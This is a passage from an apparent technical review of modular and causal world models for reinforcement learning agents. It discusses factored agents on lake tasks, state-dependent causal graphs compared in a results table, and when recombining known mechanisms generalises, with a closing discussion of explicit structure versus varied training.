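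After training on a single lake, the factored agent and the grid agent both did badly on new lakes, and the factored agent solved only about a quarter of them. After training on 15 different lakes, the factored agent did about as well on random lakes as one trained on them from the start, while the grid agent mostly moved back and forth without reaching the goal. Training that varied only the holes or only the goal was also enough for the factored agent to cope with lakes where everything changed.

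However, the factored agent had much more helpful inputs. They included the distance to the goal from each neighbouring square, accounting for holes, so it could have played perfectly by always stepping to the square with the smallest distance. After training on the 15 lakes, it still took 4.5 times as many steps as necessary. Neither agent learned a model of the transitions, so there were no modules to re-estimate. The study is better evidence for good features and varied training than for modular adaptation.

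### When the graph depends on the state

A modular model can also fail because its graph is wrong for the situation. Two boxes on a table don't affect each other until they touch. If any two of ten boxes can collide, a fixed graph needs 90 arrows between different boxes, even if only one pair is in contact at any moment. Every box has every other box as a parent, so the graph barely simplifies the model.

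Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, let the graph change with the state. Their example is a door. Pushing it has an effect when it is unlocked and none when it is locked. The model has several graphs and a rule C that assigns each state to one of them:

P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ′ | pa_u(xᵢ′), a), with u = C(s)

where pa_u gives the parents in graph u. An encoder turns the current state into a list of numbers, and the model uses the graph whose stored list is closest. A penalty on arrows helps it find the right groups of states. If the door is locked half the time, a single graph always needs the arrow from pushing to opening, while two graphs need only half an arrow on average. The agent also seeks out states where it is unsure about the arrows, and tests them by changing variables.

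This resembles the decision trees inside the office robot's modules, but here the agent learns when to switch, and it switches the whole graph at once, which could require many graphs. A building with ten doors, each locked or unlocked, would need 1,024, whereas a tree in each door's module needs only two branches.

Zhao and colleagues compared their agent with several others in a simulated chemistry task, where the state determines which objects influence which, and in a robot-arm task. They tested each model's predictions in the chemistry task after corrupting the values of some objects.

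| Model | Accuracy, 2 objects corrupted | Accuracy, 6 objects corrupted | Robot-arm reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-causal agent | 63.2 ± 13.9% | 50.0 ± 8.6% | 3.19 ± 0.14 |
| FCDL, an earlier method with state-dependent graphs | 57.8 ± 9.9% | 47.7 ± 6.7% | 2.77 ± 0.45 |
| CDL, one fixed causal graph | 35.6 ± 1.9% | 42.2 ± 1.4% | 1.10 ± 0.67 |
| Dense network | 31.1 ± 1.7% | 32.4 ± 1.8% | 2.10 ± 0.22 |
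| One module per variable | 26.5 ± 3.5% | 26.7 ± 8.3% | 0.88 ± 0.52 |

Dividing the model into one module per variable did not help by itself, since that version had the lowest score in every column. A fixed causal graph did better than the dense network in the chemistry task but worse with the robot arm. Both methods with state-dependent graphs did better than the rest, and the gap between them was usually within the spread of the results. The benefit seems to come mainly from letting the graph vary, and less from the meta-causal agent's way of exploring.

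As with CausalDreamer, this tests robustness. The researchers corrupted the state but did not change the rules, so the results don't show how quickly each model would relearn a changed rule.

### When known mechanisms can be recombined

An agent can also enter a situation that is new only as a combination of familiar parts. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain when a modular model should cope with this. Let uᵢ be the few inputs that matter to module i. Even if the full combination of state and action never occurred in training, the model can predict the next state correctly provided that

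- it has learned every module correctly, and
- every uᵢ lies within the range of inputs that module i received in training.

Suppose an administrator has never seen all 20 machines in a ring down at once. Machine 3's module depends only on machines 2 and 3. If those two have been down together before, there is already data for that module, and the same is true for each of the other 19 modules and the two machines it depends on.

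Contact makes this condition harder to meet. Nam and colleagues describe free motion, contact and grasping as different regimes, each with its own rules, and their argument applies within one regime. An agent that has only moved freely around a block has no data on what happens when it pushes the block, however well it knows the two objects separately. During contact, a module may also depend on many details of both objects, so its inputs are less likely to lie within the training range.

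Their experiments fit this account. They trained models on expert demonstrations of four tasks, then gave them new goals that called for unfamiliar combinations of familiar states and actions. Some models received the true state instead of images, which ruled out errors in vision. Planning with these models worked as well as before, or better, when the new goal required only free movement, but it got worse whenever the goal required contact. Prediction errors on the contact goals often rose 10- to 1,000-fold.

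The models were all undivided, so these failures don't show that a modular model would have succeeded. It might have had trouble with the first condition as well. In one task, the expert pushes a block and nearly always moves towards it from a distance. A network can then predict the next state from the current one alone:

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

where π is the expert's policy. Nam and colleagues found that their networks responded less to the action in regions where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. Dividing the network into modules would not supply the missing data. If the action always follows from the state, no model can separate their effects, just as no log could separate two machines on the same timer.

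### Structure or variety?

One interpretation of these results is that explicit structure supplies information that the data lack. The benefit of AdaRL's masks, the advantage of state-dependent graphs over dense networks, and CausalDreamer's gains with new backgrounds all support this interpretation. The overfitting in MechanismGrid also supports it, because further training on single rules eventually worsened the network's internal predictions for pairs of rules. A correct factored model would not have this problem for rules that act on separate modules, but it would still need a module to combine two rules that both alter the agent's movement.

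Alternatively, enough varied training may make explicit structure unnecessary. The best evidence is again from MechanismGrid, where an undivided network more than doubled its accuracy on unseen pairs of rules by using context. WARC's results also support this, since training on other games greatly increased the number of new rules it could learn. The largest models in the CLAW experiments didn't need to adapt, though they only had to cover two environments.

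The two readings differ on how the gap between the models should change as training becomes more varied. If structure only makes up for missing data, a factored model's lead should shrink as the number of training environments grows. If the lead disappears only after the undivided model has been trained on most combinations of rules, structure would still be valuable, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of rules. MechanismGrid would be a good place to test this, by giving a factored model the same training environments and the same 256 transitions as the undivided one.
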